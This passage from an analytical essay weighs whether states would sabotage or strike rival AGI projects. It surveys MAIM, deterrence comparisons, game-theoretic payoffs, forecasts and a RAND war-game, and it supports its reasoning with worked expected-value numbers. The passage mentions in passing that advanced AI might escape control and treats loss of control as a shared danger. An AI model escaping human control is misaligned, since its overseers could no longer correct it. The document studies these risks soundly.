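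Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja envisage a much smaller task, disrupting one dangerous project in a few enormous data centres. Who is right depends largely on the number of developers. If the second-best company is ten weeks behind, stopping one project achieves little, and the number of targets the attacker has to deal with is closer to Mazarr's hundreds.

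Mazarr also worries that the threat of attack might encourage a state to hurry, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could use it to block the attack. Each side would be watching the other for signs of a breakthrough that neither could define, and could easily attack by mistake. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than MAIM requires.

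Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these dangers are real but attribute them to the pursuit of superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is a fair reply to the charge that MAIM created the problem, but governments that followed their advice would prepare sabotage operations and keep their own facilities vulnerable, which could make an attack more likely.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. They identify seven features that make the threat of nuclear retaliation effective and find that AI sabotage clearly lacks four of them.

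| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney's view of the AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| A clear red line | Missing, because AI improves in small steps |
| Warning of an attack | Missing, because a rival may hide its progress |
| Knowledge of who attacked | Missing, because AI could imitate another state's methods |
| Forces that survive a first strike | Unclear |
| Retaliation that almost certainly works | Unclear, because developers could rebuild or move |
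| Weapons that stay under control | Unclear, because advanced AI might escape control |
| Shared understanding of the threat | Missing so far |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't need forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, because the threat is to stop a project before it succeeds. They also say that it doesn't need attribution, because a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it never learns who was responsible. This argument works for a simple threat but less well for gradual escalation, because a developer that mistakes sabotage for an ordinary failure won't take it as a warning.

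They also think deterrence does not need a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The exact threshold is unknown, but no one has taken down the American power grid.

But this example also supports Wildeford and Delaney's most serious objection, that the target could deter the sabotage. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. If an ambiguous threat deters China from attacking the American power grid, a similar threat might deter it from attacking American data centres.

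Wildeford and Delaney also point out that China might simply steal an American model. A defender of MAIM replied below their article that theft is a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap. It might be the most attractive form, since the thief reduces its own loss L without having to destroy anything, and the victim may take a long time to notice.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are less hostile to the idea. They list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, and think carefully designed deterrence could be one alternative to racing. But they question whether the first state with AGI could dominate the others. If it couldn't, L is much smaller and states have less reason to threaten sabotage. When Wildeford and Delaney raised the same objection, Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming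 one.

### A numerical forecast

Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* later broke the MAIM argument into three steps and estimated the probability of each. It gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, it gives a 60% chance that Chinese action would delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened too, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three steps hold.

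This is his probability that MAIM works as a form of deterrence. His probability of preventive action is higher, because the first two steps alone give 42%. The history of strikes on nuclear programs offers little support for such a high probability. But his definition includes cyberattacks and deniable sabotage as well as missiles, and two nuclear powers have never been in quite this situation.

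The result is sensitive to the probability of the first step. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Delaney estimates that the only state with superintelligence would have a more than 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, while a reader who had studied the question put the chance below 10%. If Chinese leaders were closer to the reader's view and the first step had a probability of only 20%, the overall estimate would fall from 25% to 7%.

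Delaney also thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack an American project, because Russia has little hope of competing. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI industry might prefer war if it couldn't disrupt or steal its rivals' models. Both views agree with Bas and Coe's finding that war is more likely when one side has a much lower chance of getting the technology. Most forecasts still focus on China, the country most likely to catch up.

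### Fighting to keep a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash define AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Assuming rapid technical progress, they identify the variables that would tempt a state to attack and use three scenarios to examine how this might lead to war. They conclude that the probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

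The danger depends heavily on whether leaders believe in powerful AI, as the newsletter Import AI points out in its discussion of the work. Government advisers who warn leaders about what AGI could do might help them prepare, but might also make them more willing to attack.

The finding about monopolies fits the proliferation model, and Bas and Coe's model produced a similar result. When a rival is about to get AGI too, the monopolist's relative power will fall, so it is the state that would take preventive action.

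A state that has already built AGI may also find it easier to decide to strike. Suppose that before anyone has AGI, a government thinks there is a 40% chance that the technology will shift power as much as people fear. The baseline strike is then worth 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 to it, less than the 4 it would lose by striking. A state with AGI knows what the technology can do. If the fears were justified, the same strike is worth the full 6 to that state, and better cyber weapons may have reduced what it would lose by striking.

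Some of the nuclear record fits this. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but most experts think it has had them since the late 1960s. It was therefore protecting a regional monopoly when it bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria.

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is a strong counterexample to forecasts of preventive action, since the United States let the Soviet Union catch up. A state with AGI might do the same, particularly if its AI was improving so quickly that a rival's first AGI would already be out of date. A rival with nuclear weapons could still retaliate, however far behind it was in AI.

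### Why racing might invite an attack

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that an American race for superintelligence would be extremely dangerous if two assumptions made by supporters of the race are true: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. China and Russia would then see the American project as a threat to their survival.

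The advantage would have to come from a sudden leap. If military capability improved gradually, other states could keep up by building their own systems, or see where the project was heading and intervene. Superintelligence would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence. Before it did, a rival might risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, reasoning that the United States would not want to start a nuclear war over them.

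They see three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The rival might not understand the stakes, but then the racers would be wrong to assume it did. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given its size. Or the rival might think it could win the race itself, in which case the United States couldn't be confident of winning.

Katzke and Futerman make a good argument against people who expect both a decisive advantage from AI and an undisturbed race to build it. It is less useful for predicting a war, because they accept its assumptions only for the sake of argument. James Fearon, for one, rejects the idea that AI will overcome nuclear deterrence.

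They are also optimistic about verification, because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to be separate from the wider economy. Vaynman and Volpe found arms control easiest under those conditions. That could be true of an isolated government project, but it is much less true of one that grows out of a company selling earlier models to millions of customers.

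*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, accepts that a race could cause a war and adds that the United States might lose the race or people might lose control of the AI. A weaker nuclear power might also respond to a rival's progress by letting computers decide when to launch its missiles, as the Soviet "dead hand" system could have done in part. This would not be preventive action, but it could be just as dangerous in a crisis. China does not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence, according to the paper, so the United States still has a chance to avoid provoking it.

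### When sabotage is the rational choice

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the United States and China. The first version is a prisoner's dilemma in which each state chooses once between cooperation and sabotage. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each state does better by choosing sabotage, whether or not the other cooperates. Both therefore choose sabotage and end up poorer than if they had cooperated.

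Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising because the prospect of future rounds often helps players cooperate. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes dangers that accumulate for both states, such as misuse or loss of control.

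Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the usual case for racing with a set of payoffs, and stress that only the order of the numbers is important. These payoffs can show why shared dangers matter. The last column below represents a danger that affects everyone by subtracting 1.5 from both states' payoffs for each state that races.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Own payoff without shared danger | Own payoff with shared danger |
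|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Holds back | 4 | 2.5 |
| Hold back | Races | 0 | −1.5 |
| Race | Races | 2 | −1 |

If there were no shared danger, a state would do better to race whatever its rival did. The shared danger makes it prefer to do what it expects its rival to do, whether that is racing or holding back. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think it describes superintelligence better than a prisoner's dilemma does. If the shared loss were greater than 2 for each racer, a state would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

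Two governments could therefore agree about each other's military strength and still act differently because they disagree about the danger from AI itself. A government that thinks the technology is safe will see a rival's proposal for a joint slowdown as a trick. These models also treat each country as a single player, although the US government can't choose to hold back unless it can make all its companies comply.

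### Reassurance and resilience

*Demonstrating Restraint* describes ways to make an American promise of restraint more believable. One is to make breaking the promise damaging to the United States, for example by making it publicly. Another is to remove the option of breaking it, perhaps by training AI systems to refuse to help overthrow a foreign state.

Powerful AI makes both kinds of reassurance harder. A penalty that looks large today might seem trivial to a state that has become vastly richer and stronger. Even a rival that believes the current leaders could worry that they will be replaced, or that they will become more aggressive once domination is possible.

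A rival's doubts make reassurance easier. Suppose, for example, that China would lose 100 if the United States used AI to destroy its independence. China thinks there is a 50% chance that AI could give a country the power to do this, a 50% chance that the United States would get that power, and a 50% chance that it would then use it this way. The expected loss is 12.5. A strike that averts 60% of that loss would save China 7.5, more than the 4 it would lose by striking. If American reassurance halves the last probability, the strike would save only 3.75 and would no longer be worthwhile.

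If China were certain that the United States would get the advantage, the same reassurance would only reduce China's gain from striking from 30 to 15. The reassurance would have to lower the chance of American aggression below about 7% to prevent a strike. Restraint is therefore better suited to the years before anyone knows what AI can do.

Private ownership may not reassure China much. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research on Chinese military analysts' reactions to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind. The analysts consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power. If Chinese officials still think this way, they will treat an American company's model as the US government's, even when the government has little control over the company.

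Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and also make those programs harder to attack by hiding, dispersing and defending parts of the industry. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry, along with ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy isn't meant to win the race or slow it down.

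This contradicts MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. Resilience discourages an attack by lowering s. If better protection reduced s from 0.6 to 0.3, the attacker in the baseline case would gain 3 and lose 4. But protection takes years to build, and a rival that saw its chance disappearing might attack early, as Israeli leaders considered doing before Iran moved its enrichment underground. Mazarr's promise of restraint would be most useful during those years, but a rival would also have the most reason to doubt it then.

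### How people responded in an exercise

RAND has used role-play to explore how leaders might react to an AGI project. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants played government advisers. A simulated US National Security Advisor led each discussion, and participants had to recommend a course of action to the president.

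Participants first learned that China was starting a $200 billion program to build AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked for government support. Participants had to judge whether either claim was true and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage.

Participants who expected a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. They also gave more serious consideration to options that could damage stability with China. Participants who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some advantage for an agreement with China.

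This supports the idea that a higher expected L makes people more willing to act, but the evidence is limited. The sample was only six discussions of one scenario. The exercise didn't randomly assign beliefs, so people who already favoured a hard line on China may have been more inclined to believe in a first-mover advantage. An "aggressive" response could also mean spending more on American AI, which isn't preventive action, and advisers in an exercise don't face the consequences of a war.

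CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former White House official Jacob Stokes, calls on the US government to study whether diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or military strikes could stop China from reaching AGI first. The options include strikes on Chinese data centres before China has AGI. The government could study such strikes and still reject them, as the Johnson administration did when it considered attacking China's nuclear weapons program. But the proposal makes it harder to treat China as the only possible attacker.

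### Where the forecasts disagree

The table compares four of the assessments by their treatment of the differences between AI and a nuclear program.

| Assessment | Growth | Companies | Other developers | Civilian uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Automated research could open a huge lead | Their projects count as the state's | May fall far behind | Can continue below the red line |
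| Delaney | Fast, but slow enough for China to notice | Washington takes more control if attacks begin | A close follower may not need to attack | Make an attack more escalatory |
| Mazarr | Many small, uneven steps | Part of a national industry | Staying close prevents panic | Take years to produce an advantage |
| Katzke and Futerman | A sudden leap | A state leads the project | A close race makes an attack less likely | Separate from the dangerous project |

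The disagreement about growth probably matters most, since growth also determines whether a follower a few months behind is still a serious competitor. The forecasts cover companies much less, although MAIM depends on a government being able to stop a private project when a rival threatens it.

### Two possible worlds

The earlier numbers combine into two cases. In the first, growth is gradual, followers are close behind and both countries share the benefits. In the second, one developer has a long lead and its country captures most of the gains. The preventer's loss from acting is 7 in both cases. It would lose less trade in the second case, but the target would probably defend a single leading project more heavily.

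| | Close followers and shared benefits | Concentrated lead and captured benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the target succeeds (L) | 10 | 15 |
| Share that prevention averts (s) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Gain from prevention | 1 | 9 |
| Cost of prevention (C) | 7 | 7 |
| Net result | −6 | +2 |

Neither change is enough alone. If L rises to 15 but followers stay close, prevention gains only 1.5. If the followers disappear but L stays at 10, prevention gains 6, which is still less than 7. A government would have to believe both that the target was about to gain a great deal and that stopping one project would prevent that gain.

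With L at 15, s has to be above 0.47, which means a delay of almost five years out of ten. Current gaps between developers are much smaller. But an intelligence explosion could shorten the period that matters. If an attacker thought that the next year would decide everything, a six-month delay would avert half the loss, a gain of 7.5. A second developer ten weeks behind the first would reduce that gain to about 3, so even then an attack would be worthwhile only if the leader were well ahead of other companies in its own country.

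The most useful indicator is therefore the gap between a country's best developer and its second best. If that gap grew from weeks to years, the world would move toward the second case, as it would if the capabilities index rose much faster. Neither change would be easy to see if companies stopped releasing their best models and used them only for research.

A government could also create a concentrated lead by combining several companies' chips and researchers in one national project. That could happen within months of a political decision, much faster than one company is likely to gain such a lead on its own.

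A rival could judge whether L is rising by watching for AI-driven growth in one country but not the other. American productivity growth is still too modest to show this. Restrictions that cut the rival off from the best models would make a one-sided gain more likely.

Model theft and open-weight releases would move the world back toward the first case, because they help followers keep up. A discovery that let smaller developers train good models with fewer chips would have the same effect.

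The evidence from 2026 is much closer to the first case, but a frightened government might act as though it were in the second. Even in the second case, prevention comes out ahead by only 2, which a very small risk of nuclear retaliation would cancel.
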